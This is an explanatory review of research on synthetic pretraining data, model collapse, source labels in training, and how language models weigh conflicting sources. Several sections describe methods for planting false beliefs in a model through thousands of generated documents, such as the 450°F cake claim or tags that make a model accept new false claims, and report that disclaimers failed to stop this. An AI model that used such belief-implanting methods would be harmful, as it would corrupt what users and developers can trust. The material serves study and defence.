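Developers now rewrite billions of web pages to make training data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested many ways of doing this and used the results to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. A small model, SmolLM2, produced the dataset's 1.35 billion texts by rewriting pages from FineWeb as maths problems, question-and-answer lists, tables and tutorials.

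Researchers compared datasets by training small models from scratch on about 21 billion tokens and averaging their results on twelve tests. DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus tested, scored 13.77, while a mixture of FinePhrase tables and good web pages scored 17.18. The mixture's largest gains were in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, but models trained on DCLM did slightly better on common sense.

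Rewriting also made low-quality pages useful. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a corpus of good web pages with rewritten low-quality ones, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99.

The original web text was still necessary. Training on tutorials alone gave a score of 12.32, compared with 14.30 for an equal mix of tutorials and web pages. In a test of different proportions, scores were highest when 60% to 80% of the tokens were synthetic (generated by a model).

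Rewritten text can improve a model's scores even when it is inaccurate. In a sample of 10,000 maths texts by SmolLM2, only 57.3% of the equations were correct, and 23% of the texts contained no digits at all. Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right, yet models trained on its rewrites did worse. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's texts, which had 1,897 different openings, compared with only 40 in Qwen 3's 10,000 texts. The result strongly supports using rewritten text as practice in reading and reasoning, but it is not a good reason to treat the claims in that text as evidence.

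Four of the paper's samples rewrite a page about Paul Revere Williams, an architect who died in 1980. The tutorial lists Ellen DeGeneres among his clients. She was in her early twenties when he died, so she more likely lived later in a house he had designed. The table version has a similar list under the heading "Notable Clients". If a model treated the four texts as separate sources, the repetition would count as evidence for the mistake.

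Niklaus and colleagues kept a partial link to the originals. For the samples they print, they name the Common Crawl archive file that supplied the page. Each file contains many pages, so a full link would also need the page's address or record number. The rewritten texts about Williams do not mention the original page, so a model trained on the text alone would not see the file name either.

### Model collapse and the case for keeping real data

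Critics of synthetic data point to *model collapse*, the loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the best-known result, from Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. Each generation of models produced rare material less often, so the next had fewer examples of it to learn from, until the output became repetitive.

Rare material is the first to disappear when each new model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose 1% of documents mention a fact, and each model trains on 100 documents drawn from the previous model's output. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, no later model can recover the fact from the synthetic text. If the developer keeps the original documents, the fact remains available in every generation.

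The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues uses the same reasoning. Their result concerned new synthetic data replacing the old data, but developers can add synthetic data to what they already have. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites work from 2024 showing that a model's error can stay within a fixed limit if the real data remains in the growing collection. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, reach a similar conclusion from several studies but warn that the share of real data must stay high enough.

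Recent theoretical results seem to conflict on how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed data, collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

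Much of the conflict comes from the word "collapse", which researchers have used for several different failures, as *Context Collapse* acknowledges. A model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with only real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts this as collapse if the difference is large, while an author who uses the word to mean runaway decline would not, so both proofs can be correct.

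FinePhrase avoids the worst case because each text starts from a real page and the final training mixture includes other real pages. The experiments covered only one round of rewriting, so they do not show what would happen if SmolLM2's successors were trained on FinePhrase and then used to rewrite the web again.

An average score can hide damage to rare material. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school maths problems, *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* found that synthetic data strengthened skills the model already had and weakened those it lacked. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that languages with little online text are at particular risk because generated examples can easily outnumber real ones.

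Settings that suit a single summary may be bad for a corpus. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a low temperature made overstated conclusions less likely. But Xie and Hu warn that a low temperature removes rare wording and content from generated text, which speeds up collapse in models trained on it. A developer could use a low temperature for summaries and keep the original documents to preserve variety.

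Deduplication can undo that protection. If a publisher uses a model to lightly rewrite an old page, a pipeline that keeps only the latest near-copy will discard the human version, so synthetic text replaces real text instead of adding to it. Keeping the earliest copy as well would prevent this and often preserve the record.

### Whether knowing the generator helps

If synthetic text can damage later models, a pipeline might use the generator field to decide which texts to keep. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested whether a program can infer that field from a text's wording and whether using it improves training data.

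Seven models wrote passages about financial risk, and a classifier based on word frequencies had to identify which model wrote each passage. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Version of the passage | Generator identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to avoid identification | 46.9% |
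| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

The classifier could still tell machine-written passages from human ones almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. That result probably overstates its ability, because the machine-written texts were summaries and the human ones were paragraphs from company filings.

Even when a classifier was allowed to decline uncertain cases, it gave a single, wrong answer for 41% of passages after the change of style. A pipeline should therefore record a generator inferred from wording separately from one the publisher disclosed, and assign the inferred one much lower confidence.

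For the second question, Armstrong had a small Qwen model write 160 passages, selected 80, trained the model on them and repeated the process twice. One selection rule kept the passages that were hardest for a source classifier to assign to a single known source. Another kept those that were most predictable to a separate language model. Armstrong measured the model's perplexity on human-written text after each round (higher is worse).

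Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round with the source rule, 7.54 with the predictability rule, and 7.39 with random selection. The source and predictability rules chose largely different passages, but the difference between their results was well within chance (p = 0.75). With five runs per rule, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of about 1.5 points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

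The experiment tested only one use of source information. The same model had written every candidate passage, so the rule could not favour human text over machine text or a record over its summary. The rule also could not limit how often one source appeared. For the valve corpus, the equivalent experiment would train one model on all 21 documents with equal weight and another with the eighteen derived pages together given the weight of one document, then compare the probability each model assigns to the claim that the batch was defective.

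## Training a model to learn where a claim came from

Giving the eighteen derived pages in the invented valve case less weight would reduce how much a model trains on the claim that the batch was defective, but it would not teach the model that the pages share a source. A developer could try to teach this by writing a source label into each document. In experiments, models have learned to use labels that helped them predict text, but they have mostly ignored labels marking a document as false.

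### What next-word training rewards

In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the *loss*, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The formula has no term for whether a claim is true or where it came from. Suppose "the batch was" is followed by "defective" in the valve report and in all eighteen pages derived from it. The model can reduce its loss by making "defective" more probable after those words in any document. Storing which document the words came from would not reduce the loss further.

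A source label helps a model predict text when the text differs between sources. Suppose half of the documents come from a site that uses "defective" 90% of the time and "sound" 10% of the time, and the other half come from a site with the reverse proportions. If the earlier words give no other clue, a model without labels can do no better than assign each word a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 1 bit. A model with labels can reduce the loss to 0.47 bits, so training pushes it to use them.

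Labeling a page as a summary of the valve report might help a model predict the page's length and style. But the label would not help the model predict the finding when the page agrees with the report, and agreement leads to double counting.

### Putting the web address first

Metadata conditioning adds a line about the source to each training document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, developed a version called MeCo that uses the site's address, which most web corpora already store. A page from an invented news site would look like this:

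```
URL: news.example

The investigators tested twelve valves from one batch...
```

The model reads the address and can use it to predict the text that follows. The program masks the address, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce addresses. In early trials, including those tokens in the loss slightly lowered the model's test scores.

MeCo removes the web addresses for the last 10% of training because users rarely put an address before a question, and a model always trained with them does badly without them. Gao and colleagues compared four ways of training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, then averaged each version's scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning.

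| Use of addresses in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| On every document | 50.3 |
| On 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| On every document for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. The method also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and worked on three web corpora. But while scores rose by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science, they fell by 1.6 on one about social situations. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

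The addresses could help because a model learns what kind of site an address like Wikipedia's refers to, or because they show which documents belong together. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using the same string for every document from a site. The average score was again 56.7. Topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6.

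Grouping documents therefore seems to be enough to improve test scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or may simply better organise what it learns without learning how good each group is. They did not determine which explanation is correct.

Labeling the valve pages by web address would group them wrongly. The eighteen pages are on eighteen sites, so each would get a different label, while a gardening article on one of those sites would get the same label as the valve page there. A random code for the investigation, shared by the report and all the pages derived from it, would work better. The hashed-address result suggests that a model could use such a code, but the experiment did not test groups of this kind.

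### Which labels speed up learning

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a similar model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They labeled 90% of the documents throughout training, comparing full web addresses, quality scores, and broad categories of topic and format as labels. Only the addresses sped up learning. With them, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

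This gain appeared only when the test prompt included five solved examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9 and the ordinary model scored 46.7. The longer prompt may help by giving the model more clues about the kind of document it is continuing, which would partly make up for the missing address.

The same experiments did not reproduce MeCo's advantage. With five examples, MeCo scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. The corpus, model and testing software all differed from those in the original study. Addresses helped in both studies, but the benefit of saving the unlabelled documents for the end is less certain.

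*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found that quality and topic labels could also help if they were detailed enough. For example, the rough quality score had three levels, while the detailed one ran from 25 to 50.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3 |
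| Rough quality score | 46.6 |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3 |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7 |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 47.1 |

The five tokens in the last row are identical on every document, so they contain no information about its source, yet they produced 0.4 points of the 1-point gain from full addresses. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, so it may have used them to store an estimate of that quality. A developer who tests a source label should therefore compare it with a meaningless one.

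The end of a web address often repeats words from the page's title, which the model can copy when predicting the text. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think this explains why full addresses reduced the training loss faster than any other label. Combining an address with a detailed quality score gave no lasting extra benefit.

They also tried putting the label at the end of each document and including it in the loss, so the model had to predict it from the text. Detailed topics worked best there, scoring 47.3, while addresses scored 46.8. A developer could use the same arrangement to train a model to predict whether a page is a record or a summary, though the experiment did not test that label.

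*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model of that name, describes labeling each training document with its content type, language, domain and source. The developers first included these labels in the loss and later masked them, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use them.

### Faster learning is not better judgment of sources

The tests in these studies mostly cover school subjects and common sense. None of them requires a model to judge which of two conflicting sources is more likely to be right, or how many investigations support a claim. A model could score a point higher on them and still count the valve report nineteen times.

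MeCo did raise the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 35.2 to 38.5. This result is more relevant to learning where a claim came from, but the test has only 817 questions and there was one training run, so the increase could be due to chance. A model can also avoid a well-known myth without knowing where a new claim came from.

To look for information about sources inside the model, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists wrote an article from the model's internal state while reading it. The probes did better on models trained with addresses than on an ordinary one. This shows that a model trained with addresses represents an author's style more clearly as it reads, but not that it can later connect a remembered claim with the author.

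*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) inserted an identifier into each training document, then finetuned a model on instructions to cite the identifier of the document that supported its answer. The model learned to do this when the training data also included altered versions of the documents, a technique called data augmentation. In the valve case, however, a model could correctly cite one of the derived pages for the finding without having learned that the page depends on the report.

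### Learning which tag is reliable

A model may also learn to rely on some sources more than others without being told to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a puzzle about 4,000 famous people. They gave many of them random aliases, so a model had to work out, for example, that "xyz" meant Cleopatra.

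In the first stage, the researchers finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and, separately, on questions and answers about the people behind them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as tags for reliable and unreliable definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. For example, if one defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched the answers, so one might define "abc" as Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom.

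In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the same two tags, but on no questions or answers about those aliases. All these definitions were correct, so only the tags could make the model treat them differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases introduced with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found these differences, which they describe as "small but significant", across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the person's name. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it grew as the tags more accurately indicated which definitions were correct.

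The tag could also override other evidence. When the tags were correct for 95% of the people in the first stage, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false definitions. If a model similarly learned to rely on official investigations, it might absorb an investigator's mistake more readily than a correction from an obscure site.

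The model answered the direct name question better when definitions had a tag it had never seen before than when they had the reliable tag. On that question, at least, it may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. The researchers could not explain the result, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages.

It is also unclear whether the model stored the tag along with the definition. A probe of the model's internal state could identify which tag had accompanied an alias when the alias came first, but not when the tag came first, as it did in the main experiment. The tag may therefore affect how strongly a model learns a claim without leaving a usable memory of the source. The model would need that memory if the investigators withdrew the valve report.

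Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that training on reliable definitions changes the parameters in directions that also help with the related questions. Their measurements of those directions fit this explanation but do not prove it. They caution that they used only toy datasets, and web text has no tag that cleanly separates true claims from false ones.

### How deeply a model absorbs a planted claim

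Researchers can test the effect of source labels more directly by planting a false claim in the training data. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) planted 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that assumed it was true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The team then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

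One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, although the normal temperature is 350°F. A model could learn to repeat this claim without using it elsewhere, so Slocum and colleagues used three measures of what they call belief depth.

The researchers tested whether the claim affected the model's related work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model, for instance by telling it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Finally, they used probes to see whether the model represented the claim internally like a true statement.

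Most of the planted claims passed the first two tests. Models used them in related tasks and kept defending them when another model pointed out contradictions. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were more fragile. In the strictest probing test, only the most plausible claims were indistinguishable from true statements.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the model absorbed the claims about equally well each time. On some tests, it absorbed them less well when everyday language replaced technical language. That change also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to say whether the technical wording acted as a sign of authority.

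The variety of the documents had a stronger effect. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, and even paraphrases of a single description worked. On indirect tasks, greater variety made the model much more likely to apply the claim.

This result matters for the valve pages because deduplication leaves the more varied ones. Eighteen pages are far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that the planted claims typically needed, but a widely reported claim could easily appear in that many.

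### Disclaimers that models ignored

Slocum and colleagues next added a warning to the top of every planted document. The short version described the document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both weakened the model's belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. A more conspicuous warning that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" worked no better.

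When shown a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and identified the document as false. Either they did not make that judgment during training, or it did not affect what they learned.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did work. They rewrote the material as conversations and began each with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it answers normally. Putting the same instruction in front of ordinary documents weakened the claims' effect but did not completely block it, so the conversation format seems to matter.

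In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found disclaimers similarly ineffective in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Some of the test documents came from earlier work by Mayne and colleagues, who call the problem "negation neglect". One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others described an invented dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists and 50 assorted inventions.

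Penman finetuned models on documents marked as fictional at both the beginning and the end. Afterwards, the models recognised the claims as fictional in only about 9% of answers, averaged over the four sets, compared with 15% for models trained on the same documents without the markings. These results give no sign that the markings helped, but they don't show that the markings made recognition worse either, because the unmarked result for the dentist varied widely between runs.

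Slocum and colleagues found that warnings weakened their least plausible claims. The Olympic claim is also far-fetched, but in Penman's test the model rejected it in 22% of answers with or without the markings. The difference may come from the models, since Llama 3.3 70B is nearly nine times as large as the other, or from the kind of claim, since it is physically possible for a singer to win a race.

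### Editing the gradient

Penman's remedy, called Goggles, changes how the model learns from a document instead of changing the document's text. During training, a program calculates a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. It then uses the gradient to update the parameters. Goggles is a set of small neural networks that add a correction to the gradient before each update:

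edited gradient = original gradient + correction

Goggles computes the correction from the original gradient, the signals passing through the model as it reads the document, and what the model has already learned from these documents. The updates change a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model, and leave the original parameters fixed.

Goggles first has to learn which corrections to make. Penman gave one copy of Qwen a prompt stating that a set of documents was fictional and recorded its answers to questions about them. A second copy, the student, trained on the documents through Goggles without that prompt. A program compared the two copies' answers and adjusted Goggles to bring the student's closer to the first copy's. The program also used unrelated questions, on which the student's answers were supposed to stay the same.

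This process used about 40,000 generated documents on 4,000 subjects and some of the documents by Mayne and colleagues. It took 12 hours on 16 high-end processors. Penman then froze Goggles and used it to train new adapters on documents that Goggles had never processed. The table shows how often the resulting models treated the planted claims as false.

| Training method | Olympic win | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed inventions |
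|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents marked as fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, trained to treat documents as fictional | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, trained with a stated origin | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Penman reports an overall success rate of roughly 91% for the "fictional" version, although the four scores in the table average 88%. Either is a large improvement on 9%. The models' scores on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness did not fall.

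The version with a stated origin is closer to a provenance label. Its prompt described the documents as test content that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately inserted into a training corpus. After training with this version, the model could name the origin when it was relevant. It named the origin in 79% of the answers that rejected the claims about the dentist, where every question concerned the planted material. The figure was 10% on the more varied Olympic questions and zero on neutral questions.

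A model can learn a claim along with its origin, and mention the origin only when it matters. But the prompt also said that the people and claims in the documents were fabricated. The high rejection rates therefore don't show how the model would treat a claim if it were told where the claim came from but not that it was fabricated.

In-context distillation, a simpler method, did at least as well on the two sets where Penman tried it, reaching 95% on the Olympic claim and 100% on the dentist. It trains the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy of the model that has the correct description in its prompt. But it needs new questions and answers for every subject, while Goggles needs them only once for each kind of label.

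Penman tested Goggles on a single model with 8 billion parameters, and only in finetuning with an adapter. The results don't show whether it would work in pretraining, where a model learns most of its facts, or on a much larger model. Each new kind of label and each new model requires another round of preparation. The correction also stops working if the later training uses a lower learning rate, which makes the updates smaller. A developer still has to identify which documents to send through Goggles, using markup, detection or matching.

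### Why tags worked and disclaimers failed

The models had more reason to use the tags than the disclaimers. In the puzzle about famous people, the tag helped predict other training text, because only definitions with the reliable tag fitted the answers. A disclaimer on a planted document gave no such help, because the rest of the document was written as if the claim were true, and treating the claim as false didn't make any other training text easier to predict. A model that absorbed the claim could therefore predict the documents just as well as one that remembered the warning.

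The size of the effects also matters, because a model can discount a source a little and still absorb its claims through repetition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured only a small difference between two tags, and their model still learned something from the definitions it had reason to discount. If a warning made each planted document a quarter as effective, for example, the 40,000 documents would have the effect of 10,000, which was still enough for the more plausible claims.

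More recent work supports the idea that a label has to be useful across many examples. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of different false claims. Before each document, they added a tag containing the claim it assumed and masked the tag, as MeCo does with addresses. They then put a new false claim in the tag and questioned the model.

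Before this training, in 9% of its answers to simple questions, the model acted on the new claim without mentioning the tag. The share rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. With so many claims, the model could probably predict the documents more easily by reading the tag than by memorising every claim. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues used only one claim, so the model could memorise it and ignore the label.

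Sutradhar and Roger had the opposite goal from teaching a model to report its sources, since they counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned where the claim came from. Their tag was also present when the model answered, so the model did not have to remember a label from training, which is harder. Still, the experiment shows that a masked label can strongly affect what a model treats as true.

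The result on credible institutions is harder to reconcile with the tag experiment. Attributing the planted claims to respected institutions did not strengthen them, as it should have if ordinary pretraining had taught Llama to learn more from reliable sources. A name inside a document may be a weaker signal than a tag at the start, or models may not learn much about reliability from ordinary web text. Until someone repeats the tag experiment on realistic data, developers should not assume that a model will learn on its own which sources deserve more weight.

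These results suggest that a source label needs training examples in which the label changes the right answer. The tag experiment, Goggles, and the experiment that taught a model to cite document identifiers all had such examples. Only adding "summary" to the top of eighteen pages does little to teach a model to use the label.

### A label for summaries

The disclaimers in these experiments marked documents as false or fictional, and the tags in the puzzle separated correct definitions from incorrect ones. A label such as "summary of the valve report, version 1", by contrast, shows only that the page adds no new evidence about the valves, and the page may still be entirely accurate.

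A model that treated this label as meaning "fictional" would make a new mistake by rejecting the claim because it appears in a summary. That would be as wrong as becoming certain of the claim after reading eighteen summaries.

None of the experiments described here tested such a label. Document identifiers name a source but do not show that one document depends on another, and Penman's stated origin came with the information that the claims were false. Goggles could in principle learn a "summary" label, but only if the copy of the model with the label in its prompt handled it correctly, for example by answering that eighteen pages report a single investigation.

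A direct test could use many invented accidents, each with six web pages. For half of the accidents, all six pages would summarize one investigation. For the other half, three pages would summarize one investigation and three would summarize another. These two investigations would reach the same finding, but their errors would be independent. Each page would carry a code identifying the investigation it summarizes, and some training examples would be questions about how many investigations had found a defect.

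The developer would then ask the model about accidents that did not appear in those examples, with no codes in the prompt. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a similar separation for news articles labelled by web address, country and continent. It compares models trained with and without the labels, and tests each model with and without them. The developer would also train a second model with the codes shuffled between pages, to see whether any improvement came from the information in the codes or merely from having a code.

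At the valve case's error rates, the correct probability is 0.6 after one investigation and 0.9 after two. A model that had learned only to count pages would give the same probability in both cases.

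## Testing whether a model trusts records over summaries

A tester can measure how a model weighs sources by asking it a question and including documents in the prompt that give different answers. This takes much less compute than a training experiment, and the tester controls every document. Researchers usually say that a model "prefers" or "trusts" a source if its answers tend to follow that source. None of the experiments below compares a record with summaries of it, but they show which other influences such a test would have to rule out.

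### Repetition can outweigh authority

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on invented people, buildings, products and events. Each prompt had two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. Using tables removed differences in writing style. They recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probability moved. They ran all 7,440 conflicts in both orders.

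Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one table from a government agency against a social media claim that appeared in three different ways.

| Form of the social media claim | Average shift caused by the extra support |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.0 points |
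| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when there were two tables, even when both came from the same user and the second added no evidence. The models kept the government's answer when a single table named two users. Most of the effect therefore came from repeated text rather than from the number of people who made the claim.

Telling the models that "simple repetition" should not influence them weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues therefore finetuned a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. The training minimized this loss, in which D measures the gap between two sets of answer probabilities:

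loss = 0.2 × D(original without repeat, copy without repeat) + 0.8 × D(original without repeat, copy with repeat)

The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second removes the effect of the repeat. Finetuning and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points when a claim from a government source conflicted with an unattributed one. The preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The finetuning used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

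The fix has so far worked on one small model and on exact copies, which deduplication could have removed anyway. Reworded summaries are harder to handle. A model that had learned to ignore every repeated claim would also wrongly ignore a second statement that came from a separate investigation.

### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

A model may correctly identify a source as poor and still repeat its claims. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found this in models from mid-2025. For the test, GPT-4o wrote pages about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction. Each page had a web address, and the prompt also included unrelated web pages. The tested models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

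The table gives the range of failure rates across the sources. In the first task, the only page with an answer was unreliable, and the model should have declined to answer. In the second, a reliable page contradicted the unreliable one. In the third, the model wrote a summary and should have left out the unreliable page's facts.

| Model | Only an unreliable page | Two conflicting pages | Summary |
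|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

All the models could rank the sources correctly when asked, and o4-mini usually chose the better of two conflicting pages. But it almost always repeated a bad page when it had no better one. So a model that passes a test with the valve report in its prompt might still repeat a faulty summary when the report is missing.

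Experiments on later models have found a similar gap. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In one version, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, far below the others' figure of about 82%, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 customers, a correctly calculated interval would be about four percentage points wide.

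When the models reviewed the analyst's message alone, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. To measure its influence in the full discussion, Pradhan and Goley calculated:

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

An estimate of 60% would give (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67. Across three scenarios, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of methods had about 74% as much effect as adding valid ones. This is partly due to a lack of skill, because in the marketing scenario no model found the flaw more than 23% of the time, even in isolation.

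A checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for lowered Opus 4.5's influence score to 0.28 for impossible statistics, but also to 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. The description fits GPT-5.4 less well, since its scores fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. In a valve test, a summary may therefore gain influence just by including invented decimal places, so the report and the summaries should give equally precise numbers.

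Models also make little use of what they have learned about real publishers. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 news sites had given a different figure. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of a model's revision correlated at only about 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at distinguishing between sources. GPT-5, the newest model tested, kept 92% of its correct answers when given a false figure, but the size of its revisions still had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability.

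The low correlation has two causes. The models had only moderate knowledge of which sites were reliable. When the researchers asked them to rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' measured reliability. The models also applied that knowledge incompletely, since their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. In about 48% of all trials the answer did not change, which leaves less room for a source effect to appear. Two smaller models gave similar results when the prompt stated that a web search had verified the quotation.

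### Stated reliability and hearsay

Models respond more strongly when the prompt contains evidence of a source's reliability. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models the records of two invented villagers who forecast river levels. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. For new forecasts, the models gave the better forecaster's claims between 15.5 and 41.1 points more credence. If rises and falls are equally likely, taking the records at face value gives probabilities of 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B's gap was close to this, while Llama 3.3 70B's was far too small.

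Simply stating how reliable a source is has less predictable effects. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, then repeated each question with a claim that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the claim, and shows how often the model switched to the wrong option when the prompt said the source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

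| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A model that is only 60% sure of its answer has good reason to switch to the answer of a source that is right 90% of the time. Qwen3-32B's switching is harder to justify because it followed poor sources as often as good ones. The study did not report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so the smallest percentages may be noise.

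The models switched 41.1% of the time when told "A subject expert chose option X", but only 12.5% of the time when told "Most people who saw this question chose option X". The weak effect of the majority can be consistent with the strong effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found, because this experiment described the majority in a single sentence. Similarly, the single table naming two users had little effect. Both results suggest that twenty pages making a claim would influence a model more than one sentence stating that twenty pages make it.

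*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared how far models shift towards a source's suggestion with how far they should. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Its choice has a likelihood ratio of 3*r*/(1 − *r*), which is 1 when *r* = 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. Raising the source's declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the log-odds of its choice by 5.89. The increase was 1.46 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4-E2B. Both models even moved towards the suggestions of a source that the prompt described as never right. The method applies to frontier models, but the exact figures probably do not, because the models tested are very small.

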